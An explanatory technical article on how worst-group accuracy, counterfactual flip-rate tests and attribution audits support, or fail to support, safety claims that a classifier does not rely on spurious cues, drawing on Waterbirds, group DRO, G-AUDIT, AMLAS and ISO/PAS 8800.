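# Worst-group accuracy, counterfactual tests and attribution audits as evidence that a model does not rely on spurious features

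## What "the model does not rely on this cue" means as a safety claim

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, such as X-rays that radiologists have marked "pneumonia" or "healthy". Any property of the input that helps predict the label, called a cue, can end up in the rule. Some cues are part of the task, such as bill shape in identifying birds, while others only happen to accompany the right answer. For example, if most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, and that hospital marks its films with a metal tag, then the tag predicts pneumonia and a model can score well by detecting the tag.

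The tag is a spurious feature, or spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The association can therefore fail when the model is deployed. The model may perform badly at a hospital with different tags, and its accuracy on the original data would not have revealed this risk.

Developers who want to use a model where errors can hurt people therefore have to show more than good average accuracy. They usually offer accuracy on the part of the data where the model does worst, or tests and training data in which they altered the suspect cue, or attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. People cite all of these to support the claim that "the model does not rely on this cue", but that claim has several meanings, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

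### How standard training picks up a spurious cue

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study the problem in a controlled setting. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a new background. The label "waterbird" covers seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and "landbird" covers all other species. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

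A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of a cue, such as waterbirds on land. Two labels and two backgrounds therefore make four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to, so a training example with a group label consists of an image, a class and a group. Sagawa and colleagues had group labels for every image because they had chosen the backgrounds themselves.

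The training set holds 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. Given the 95/5 split, the rest should be about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land.

Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

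Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together make up about 1.2% of the weight in the average. A rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it found water, and "landbird" otherwise, would get 95% of the training images right. It would misclassify every image in the two rare groups and no others. Learning what the birds look like could therefore add at most five percentage points to average accuracy.

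Real networks do not follow such a crude rule, but they are under the same pressure. When Sagawa and colleagues applied a strong penalty on large weights, a network with standard training correctly classified 97.6% of the training images but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. Without the strong penalty, it correctly classified every training image, and its weakness on the worst group appeared only on new images.

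For testing, the researchers split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because an ordinary random split would have left too few rare images to measure. On this test set, the rule that water means waterbird would score 50%. The researchers noted that they could split the birds evenly only because they were generating the images. A developer with ordinary hospital or road data can't do this.

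### Three claims behind one sentence

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue alone changes some of its predictions. Strictly, "the model does not rely on this cue" means that changing the cue alone changes none of them. People also use the phrase for a weaker claim and a stronger one, so it helps to name each claim separately.

The performance claim is that no defined group falls below a threshold. If $\text{Acc}_g$ is the share of correct predictions in group $g$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the claim reads

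$$\min_{g} \text{Acc}_g \geq \tau$$

The quantity on the left is the worst-group accuracy.

The invariance claim is that the model's output does not change when only the cue changes. Formally, $f(x') = f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the class the model gives to input $x$, and $x'$ is the same input with only the cue altered. The flip rate is the share of test inputs for which this equality fails.

The mechanism claim is that the model's internal computation does not use the cue. This claim has no equally simple formula, but it means roughly that no step in computing the output uses information about the background.

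Only one of these claims implies another. If no step of the computation uses the background, then changing the background alone cannot change the output, so the mechanism claim implies the invariance claim. Everything else comes apart in easy examples:

- A model that answers "landbird" to every image has a flip rate of zero. It also has a worst-group accuracy of zero, since it misses all the waterbirds.
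- Take a test set that shows every waterbird twice, once on each background, and a model that gets 98% of them right on water and 85% on land. With a threshold of 80% the model passes for both groups. Yet at least 13 in every 100 waterbirds change class when the background changes.
- A network could first sort images by background and then apply one of two separate bird detectors. As long as the two detectors agree on every test image, the flip rate is zero, although the computation plainly uses the background. The detectors might still disagree in fog.

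The second example matters most in practice because worst-group accuracy is a natural metric to report. Sagawa and colleagues expected a model that had learned the background correlation to do badly on the groups where the correlation fails. A developer who cites a good worst-group score as proof of non-reliance is reasoning in the opposite direction, from performance to reliance, and that expectation does not justify the inference.

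Whether the performance claim is enough for safety on its own depends on how confident the developer is that each group will look the same in use as it did in the test. If the model reaches the accuracy threshold in every group, it also reaches it in any mixture of those groups, because the accuracy of a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. The claim therefore still holds if waterbirds on land become common. It does not cover changes within a group, such as a desert background where the test images had only forest. A model that still depends on the background may fail on such images, and the worst-group score gives no information about whether it will.

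### One named cue, or any cue at all

Each claim can also be made about one named cue, such as the background, or about spurious features in general, which include cues that nobody has thought of.

| Claim | For one named cue | For any spurious cue | Evidence usually offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Every group formed from the label and this cue reaches the threshold | Every group that some spurious cue could form reaches the threshold | Worst-group accuracy |
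| Invariance | Changing this cue never changes the predicted class | Changing anything irrelevant to the task never changes the predicted class | Flip rate on edited inputs |
| Mechanism | No step of the computation uses this cue | The computation uses only cues that belong to the task | Attribution maps |

Establishing the narrow claims one cue at a time does not establish the broad ones, partly because the number of groups doubles with each added two-valued cue. With two labels and $k$ such cues, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. Sagawa and colleagues once used five attributes of face photographs and a two-valued hair-colour label, which made 64 groups. Ten cues would make 2,048 groups, and a training set the size of Waterbirds would then average little more than two images per group.

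A deeper problem is that the list of possible cues has no natural end. Every working model uses some cues, so someone has to judge which ones are spurious. Birdwatchers reasonably take habitat into account, but the background in Waterbirds counts as spurious because the task is to recognise the bird itself. The broad claim therefore depends on a judgement about the task as well as on measurements of the model.

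This explains much of the appeal of attribution maps. A developer must already have a cue in mind to compute a worst-group score or a flip rate. Someone looking through attribution maps does not, and might notice weight on a hospital tag that nobody had suspected. Whether people do notice such cues has to be tested, and the hope that they will is not evidence for the broad claim.

A developer can add copies of the training images with the background swapped and the label kept, which should weaken the association between background and label. Unlike the results in the table, these edits are evidence only of how the developer trained the model. They give a reason to expect a low flip rate, but the developer still has to measure it on the finished model.

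### Where such claims enter safety work

In many industries, a developer has to present a safety case before a system goes into use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument starts from a top claim and splits it into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one. The argument includes its assumptions and setting, and does not hold outside them. "The detector does not rely on the background" would be one of the smaller claims, and its exact wording determines what evidence is needed to support it.

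*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sketches a safety argument for a camera-based object detector in a self-driving car. Its top claim is that the risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies (failures that occur although no part has broken) is acceptable. The paper divides this claim by the cause of the failures, and one of the causes it lists is hidden correlations in the setting of the training samples, which are spurious cues.

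Engineers can review the code of ordinary safety-critical software, but they cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann therefore proposed saliency maps, another name for attribution maps, as a partial substitute for code review. A person would check whether the highlighted regions were plausible, and would also use them to find out why a test had failed. This is evidence for the mechanism claim, with no cue named in advance. Burton and colleagues reported no trial of whether the check catches anything, wanted more than one source of evidence under each smaller claim, and called for work to demonstrate that new verification techniques are effective. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still describe gaps between the assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional ones,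 and they expect their own extensions to only partly close them.

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a fuller procedure. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer fills in an argument pattern with evidence from the project. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, expect the safety requirements to cover at least performance and robustness, where robustness means that the model keeps its required performance while listed features of the environment vary. In their worked example, a stop-sign detector, the list covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

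That is a performance claim over named conditions. All six conditions make a sign harder to see, and none is a cue that a detector could use in place of the sign, as it might use the look of a junction. A developer can add such a cue to the list, and AMLAS then has a place for the evidence, but someone has to think of the cue first. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that the list is sufficient, and in an AMLAS safety case the claim that the model does not rely on any such cue depends mostly on that justification.

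AMLAS is still current guidance. The University of York offers it for download on its *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, with example cases on satellite wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before deployment, which is also the setting of Waterbirds. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

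For cars, the International Organization for Standardization has also published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. Hawkins (2025) restates its verification requirement in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. To conform, the developer must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties".

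The second half of that requirement covers spurious cues without mentioning them, since reliance on a hospital tag or a forest background is a clear case of an unintended property. The requirement is of the broad kind because it concerns unintended properties in general, so a worst-group score for one suspect background would answer only a small part of it. How much confidence is enough remains a matter for argument, because ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements, and concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. The developer therefore has to choose which of the claims to make and defend that choice.

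ISO now lists the 2024 specification as "to be revised", and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a successor series as projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods, such as machine learning, in more detail. ISO also began work in June 2026 on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. All three projects are at an early stage, so the 2024 wording is still current. Like other ISO documents, the specification is voluntary, and a carmaker does not have to meet it unless it claims conformity or is bound by a contract or law to do so.

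## Listing the suspect cues and defining the groups

Worst-group accuracy and flip rates both require a named cue, so an evaluator starts by listing the cues that a model might use. The tests cover only the cues on this list. Specialists in the field can name some of them, and the evaluator can find other candidates in the data collection records. Statistical audits of the dataset then help decide which to test first.

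### Following the data back to their source

Spurious cues often come from how people collected the data. One way to find them is to trace an example from its origin to the training file and ask at each step whether the classes might differ. For a medical image, this includes asking why a doctor ordered it, which device and operator produced it, and what treatment the patient had already received.

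Specialists can often answer such questions from memory. Dermatologists know that clinicians sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion, which makes ink a cue for cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned this association and produced 40% more false positives on images with markings. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a dataset of skin images from two clinics, one that mainly treated high-risk patients and a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers beside lesions to track their growth. A model could therefore predict cancer from the image quality or the ruler.

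Many datasets also come with metadata, such as the site, device, operator and date. An evaluator can use these fields without knowing what the cue looks like. A clinic field, for example, covers the camera, the rulers and every other local practice at once. If the model relies on the clinic, the evaluator still has to find out which of these it uses.

The metadata also have to be specific enough to distinguish individual devices. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of photoacoustic imaging, which combines light with ultrasound detection to show blood vessels. The researchers trained networks to identify which of four devices had produced an image, using images from two studies of peripheral artery disease. The networks were right every time, although some of the devices were the same model. When the device correlated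 with the patients' health, networks that were supposed to detect disease used the device's signature instead. Recording only the model name would have hidden this cue, so evaluators should ask for serial numbers. The study covered only four devices and one young technology, so it can't show how common such signatures are.

Developers may also need to add cues to the list after dealing with the first ones. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports on models that used differences in X-ray equipment and site markers. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the models learned other hidden patterns.

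### Ranking the suspects with Data AUDIT

A list made in this way can be too long to test in full. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) developed a method for ranking the suspect cues before training. They reasoned that a cue is dangerous only if it predicts the label (utility) and a model can read it from the input (detectability).

Utility is the mutual information between the cue $A$ and the label $Y$:

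$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of its uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the entropy that remains once the cue is known. In the Waterbirds training set, the label has an entropy of about 0.78 bits. Knowing the background reduces this to about 0.24 bits, so the background has a utility of about 0.54 bits. Calculating the utility requires only the label and cue value for each image.

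Detectability takes more work, because the evaluator has to train networks to predict the cue from the image:

1. Split the dataset into parts, typically three.
2. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the cue, and apply it to the part left out. Repeat until every image has a prediction $\hat{A}$ from a network that did not train on it.
3. Measure how much the predictions reveal about the true cue among images with the same label:

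$$CMI(\hat{A};A \mid Y) = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y)$$

4. Shuffle the cue values among similar examples many times and recompute the measure, to see how large it gets by chance. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, count the cue as detectable.

The comparison within each label matters because a network can seem to detect a cue that is not in the image. Pavlak and colleagues showed this with an "invisible artifact", a made-up tag they assigned to a set of skin images without changing the images themselves. They varied how often the tag agreed with the diagnosis. Networks predicted the tag well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions and guess the tag from those. Within each diagnosis, the predictions carried no information about the tag, and the measure was correctly about zero.

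The researchers also checked that the method finds cues that are present. They added random noise to images and weakened it until people could no longer see it. At one very faint level, networks predicted the noise with an AUC of only 0.71, and the test still flagged it. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a tenth of that noise level, the AUC was 0.53 and the test did not flag the noise.

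To test whether a high rank predicts harm, the researchers planted several kinds of artefact at different levels of utility and trained models to recognise malignant lesions. They then compared each model's AUC on a test set with the training association and on one with the association reversed, so that benign images had the artefact and malignant ones did not. The method detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations. All four misses involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the models. Models lost more AUC as utility rose, and among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

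These are good results for planted artefacts in one dataset. For real cues, Pavlak and colleagues examined the recorded attributes of the same collection, HAM10000, which holds 10,015 skin images from two sites. All the attributes were detectable. The source of the image ranked as the greatest concern, followed by skin tone, rulers and ink markings. The researchers left age, sex and body location out of the ranking because these are relevant to the diagnosis. This exclusion required medical judgement, since the method cannot be used to determine clinical relevance.

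The detectability score can miss a cue that follows the label very closely. If every malignant image had a ruler and no benign image did, the ruler would not vary within either class, so its score would be zero even though it would be the most dangerous cue in the dataset. An evaluator should therefore look at utility first and treat a cue that predicts the label almost perfectly as suspect, whatever its detectability score.

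### What G-AUDIT adds

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have since extended the method under the name G-AUDIT. ICT&health reported in July 2026 that their results had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Making G-AUDIT work on text and tables as well as images required changing how it measures detectability.

In a skin image, the disease affects what the camera records, so the label is a cause of the input. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each label, for much the same purpose as Data AUDIT's comparisons within labels. With ten attributes, two labels and three parts, the evaluator would have to train 60 small networks.

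In other tasks the input influences the label, as when a patient's condition on arrival in intensive care affects whether the patient dies. Comparing only patients with the same outcome would then create false associations. Suppose injury and disease are unrelated but can both be fatal. Among the patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so data about disease would seem to predict who was injured. For such tasks G-AUDIT compares all patients together. The evaluator therefore has to decide before starting whether the input influences the label or the label influences the input.

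G-AUDIT also uses a cue's utility to estimate how much performance a model could lose by relying on it. The evaluator plants a cue that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and trains a model at each of several levels of utility. The evaluator then reverses the cue's association with the label in the test data and measures how much AUC each model loses. A real cue with the same utility should cause no greater loss, since it is at most as easy to detect. The measured loss is therefore an approximate upper limit on the risk from the real cue, but it does not show whether a particular model uses that cue.

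The Jerusalem Post reports that G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the highest risks in a set of skin images. Few clinicians would have listed image height as a suspect cue. The networks received every image at 224 by 224 pixels, so they must have inferred the original size from indirect traces, perhaps of stretching. In health records used to recognise stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty ranked above the patient's race and sex for several tasks. An evaluator who checked only legally protected attributes would have missed clinical specialty.

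The audit is worth running on the test data too, because a model's reliance on a cue can go unnoticed if the cue also predicts the label there.

### Cues that the audit cannot screen

Both methods need the cue's value for every example they analyse. If nobody recorded which images contain a ruler, the evaluator cannot compute the ruler's utility or train a network to predict it. An audit can therefore rank only the suspect cues that were recorded. Rulers may still show up indirectly through another field, such as the clinic, if only one clinic used them.

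If the dataset does not record a suspect cue, the evaluator can ask people to annotate a random sample of images for it and run the audit on that sample. Algorithms can also infer groups without such annotations, but their output needs checking too.

An audit that considers cues one at a time can miss even recorded ones. Suppose one clinic places rulers beside all its malignant lesions and none of its benign ones, while another does the reverse. If the clinics have the same size and cancer rate, neither the clinic nor the ruler predicts cancer alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Pavlak and colleagues' assumption that any relationship between a cue and the label will show up as positive mutual information fails here. The evaluator could catch this case by treating each pairing of clinic and ruler status as one value of a combined cue. However, the number of combinations grows quickly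 with the number of cues, so specialists would have to suggest which ones to try.

### Why a performance gap can point to the wrong groups

After listing the suspect cues, the evaluator combines each one with the labels to form groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that building the groups around the attribute with the largest accuracy gap can lead developers to the wrong cue.

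A chest X-ray model performed better for one sex. Researchers tried rebalancing the training data by sex, but this did not help. Other researchers later found that men and women in the data differed in how often they had chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model was using to predict disease. After balancing the test data for drains and wires, they found that the model performed equally well for both sexes.

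Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, faces, online comments and chest X-rays. In the X-ray version, the label is whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the spurious cue is a pacemaker. The presence of a pacemaker matches the label for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, or 87.5% overall. In the final test set, the pacemaker does not predict the label.

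With standard training, accuracy on the X-rays fell from 89.8% on validation data, which had the same correlation as the training data, to 65.9% on the final test. The gaps were misleading:

| Accuracy gap on chest X-rays | Validation data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Between the sexes | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| With and without a pacemaker | 5.8 points | 22.0 points |

A developer with only the validation data would have blamed sex. The choice of groups also changes the reported score. On the final test, the same model's worst-group accuracy on the same images was 63.3% when the researchers grouped patients by sex and 55.4% when they grouped them by whether they had a pacemaker.

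The researchers then trained models with four methods for reducing bias, using up to 15 groupings with each. Two of the methods reweight the data. Resampling draws equally from every group, while group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The other two methods change the model. One gives each group its own output layer, and the other makes the network's internal representations more alike across groups. In all, they trained 306 models.

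Some groupings raised AUC on the final test by more than 0.10 over standard training, while others lowered it by up to 0.04 with reweighting and up to 0.14 with a method that changes the model. Grouping by the second attribute, which is sex in the X-rays, made results worse than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments and did not reduce the gap that had motivated it. The next table averages the results of the two reweighting methods over the four datasets. Its accuracies and gaps compare the two values of the second attribute, and its last column measures how far the reweighted data remain from the final test data.

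| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points | 0.527 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points | 0.527 |
| Label and spurious cue | 77.9% | 3.2 points | 0.113 |
| Label, spurious cue and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points | 0 |

Each sex already made up half of the X-ray data, so sampling equally from both left the proportions unchanged, and the presence of a pacemaker still matched the label in 87.5% of cases. Sampling equally from the four combinations of label and pacemaker status reduced that to 50%, which removed the overall correlation.

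To compute the distance, let $w_i$ be the share of each of the eight combinations of label, cue and second attribute after reweighting. In the final test set each combination has a share of 1/8. The figures in the table follow from

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{w_i}$$

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of proportions are the same. Its absolute correlation with test performance was between 0.73 and 0.97 across the datasets and reweighting methods. Grouping by label and cue leaves a small distance because most of the examples that break the correlation between label and cue come from one sex.

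Unchanged proportions explain why a grouping fails to help, but not why it does harm. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods are somewhat worse than standard training when the proportions stay the same. The average harm in the table is about one percentage point, less than the variation between repeated runs. The right groups produce a gain of seven to nine points.

The researchers knew the true cause because they had built it into the data, and they acknowledge that a developer rarely knows it. They advise against mitigation when nobody knows whether the available attributes are related to the bias. However, they changed the groups only for training and do not recommend dropping a group from evaluation. A hospital that cares about equal performance for men and women should still measure it, even if grouping patients by pacemaker works better for training.

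### Coarse and fine groups

A coarse group can hide failures in its subgroups because its accuracy is a weighted average of theirs. Splitting a group therefore either lowers the measured worst-group accuracy or leaves it unchanged. Alloula and colleagues cite work on clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. In their own experiments, finer groups made no significant difference to training, but some of these were random halves of existing groups, which add no information about the cue.

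The limit on splitting is the amount of data, as the stop-sign detector in Hawkins's guide to ISO/PAS 8800 illustrates. Its safety requirements cover rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage at three. That makes

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

possible combinations. One of the data requirements asks for samples of "each viable combination" of these features. The example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, or about 1,209 per class. If they were spread evenly, each class would have 0.7 images per combination. The fifth of the images set aside for internal testing would provide 0.14.

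Counting only "viable" combinations helps somewhat, because some may never occur on the road. If only a quarter were viable, each class would have an average of 2.8 images per combination, still far too few to measure accuracy. Real images are also spread unevenly. Hawkins reports too few with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Adding a spurious cue to the six features would make the shortage worse, since even a cue with two values, such as whether a junction is in view, would double the number of combinations to 3,456.

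An evaluator can instead form groups from two features at a time. The largest table, such as rain by fog, has 16 cells, each with about 75 images of each class if the images are spread evenly. These groups would reveal a detector that fails in fog at night, but might miss one that fails only when the sign is also dirty. Hawkins covers some of the more complex cases by asking experts which combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, are hard for human drivers or have troubled earlier automated systems. The verification data then include extra images of those combinations.

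A sensible default is to define groups by combining each high-ranking spurious cue with the label separately, and to combine several cues only where someone can explain how they might interact. The safety case should record that explanation and the reason for merging any groups, because both choices affect the worst-group score.

The group labels also need to be accurate, more so for testing than for training. When Alloula and colleagues deliberately mislabelled groups, the reweighting methods lost performance once the errors exceeded 10%, but still did better than standard training. Far fewer errors can distort a test score. Suppose a test set has the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, with 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, and annotators record the wrong background for 5% of them. About 53 images from the common group would then join the 53 correctly labelled images in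 the rare one. If the model is right on 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, its measured accuracy for waterbirds on land would be about 78% instead of 60%.

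## Measuring worst-group accuracy with its uncertainty

Worst-group accuracy is easy to compute once every test example has a reliable group label. It is harder to judge how strong the resulting evidence is, because the lowest score often comes from one of the smallest groups, where a few images can change accuracy by several points.

### What the score covers

Let $P_g$ be the distribution from which the examples of group $g$ come. The risk of a group is the model's expected loss on it, and the worst-group risk is the highest of these:

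$$R_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))], \qquad R(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $R_g$ is the group's error rate and the true worst-group accuracy is $1 - R(\theta)$. Training uses a smoother loss that also depends on the model's confidence, so the group with the highest training loss does not always have the lowest accuracy.

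The earlier argument that a threshold met in every group also holds for any mixture of them works for risk too. If a population $Q$ mixes the groups in proportions $q_g$, which add up to 1, the model's expected loss there is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) \leq R(\theta)\sum_g q_g = R(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when $Q$ consists entirely of the worst group, so the worst-group risk is the highest risk that any mixture can produce.

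The proof assumes that each $P_g$ stays the same, and this can fail even when no new kind of image appears. Suppose half the test images of waterbirds on land show bamboo and half show broadleaf forest. A model that gets 95% right on bamboo and 75% on broadleaf scores 85% for the group. In a country without bamboo it would score 75%, well below its measured worst-group accuracy. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a stricter definition, the worst performance over all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the data, such as 5%. That would reveal the low accuracy on broadleaf images, but it would not cover images unlike any in the test data.

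### Sagawa's experiments and group DRO

The use of this score for spurious cues goes back to Sagawa and colleagues. They compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), one of the reweighting methods that Alloula and colleagues later used. Group DRO directly minimises the worst-group risk, an objective Sagawa and colleagues took from earlier work on shifts in labels and data sources. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the model had to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious cue was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

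The researchers started from a ResNet50, a common image network that had already learned from other photographs, and trained it further on each dataset. These are their test results:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
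| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, group adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

With standard training, the CelebA model classified hair colour correctly in 94.8% of all images but in less than half of the images in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the Waterbirds averages by weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set, rather than its share of the evenly split test set, so waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%.

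Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it takes an example from some group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}'}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$$

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes, and the $q'_{g'}$ are the weights before rescaling.

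On CelebA, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy at first. The network was large enough to fit every training image, even those from rare groups, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. The average and maximum group losses were therefore also close to zero, and minimising one was almost the same as minimising the other. As with standard training on Waterbirds, the poor accuracy on the worst group appeared only on new images. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, but it remained far below the average accuracy.

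Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, constraints that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They raised one such constraint, a penalty on large weights, from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Under this penalty the network could no longer avoid training errors, and the training objective determined which groups they affected. Standard training sacrificed accuracy on the rare group. Group DRO still classified 97.5% of the training images in its worst Waterbirds group correctly, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Stopping after a single pass through the data worked about as well, with worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

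In the penalised Waterbirds model, the gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The last row of the table comes from adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training favours the small group more than it would based on loss alone.

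Resampling equally from every group is simpler than group DRO. In a separate comparison with more tuning, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% on CelebA, against 88.9% for group DRO. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues report imply that the worst group has about 180 test images, so the two methods differ by about ten images. This difference is about 1.5 times its standard error if one treats the two scores as independent, which is weak evidence that group DRO is better on this dataset. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) later compared seven training methods on eight image datasets and found that simple balancing performed about as well as group DRO on nearly all of them.

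### How many test examples a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a group's true accuracy is at least $\tau = 95\%$, with 95% confidence. This means that a model below the threshold should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A model with true accuracy $p$ gets all $n$ test examples right with probability $p^n$, so if the developer allows no errors, the test needs

$$\tau^n \leq \alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \tau} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

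where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false pass. The developer needs 59 examples, and they have to be independent. Fifty-nine frames from one video of a gull provide much less evidence than 59 photographs of different gulls.

With several groups, the number of examples needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the safety case needs only the single claim that every group reaches 95% accuracy, 59 examples per group are still enough. If any group's true accuracy is below 95%, the developer would make this claim falsely only if that group passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other groups there are. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the general rule that a conclusion requiring every test to succeed needs no correction for the number of tests, and traces the rule to a 1982 paper by Berger.

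A correction becomes necessary when the developer makes a separate claim about each group and wants all of them to hold together. This happens, for example, when some groups fail and the developer proposes to use the model only for those that passed. If four groups all lie just below the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of groups $m$, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%:

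$$n \geq \frac{\ln(\alpha/m)}{\ln \tau}$$

| Groups | Per group, one claim about all | Total | Per group, separate claims (Bonferroni) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 59 | 236 | 86 | 344 |
| 1,728 | 59 | 101,952 | 204 | 352,512 |

The last row uses the 1,728 combinations of conditions from the stop-sign example. Its Bonferroni total is almost seven times the size of that example's whole dataset and would cover only one class of sign. Most of the increase comes from the number of groups, which grows by a factor of 1,728, while the correction multiplies the sample by only about 3.5.

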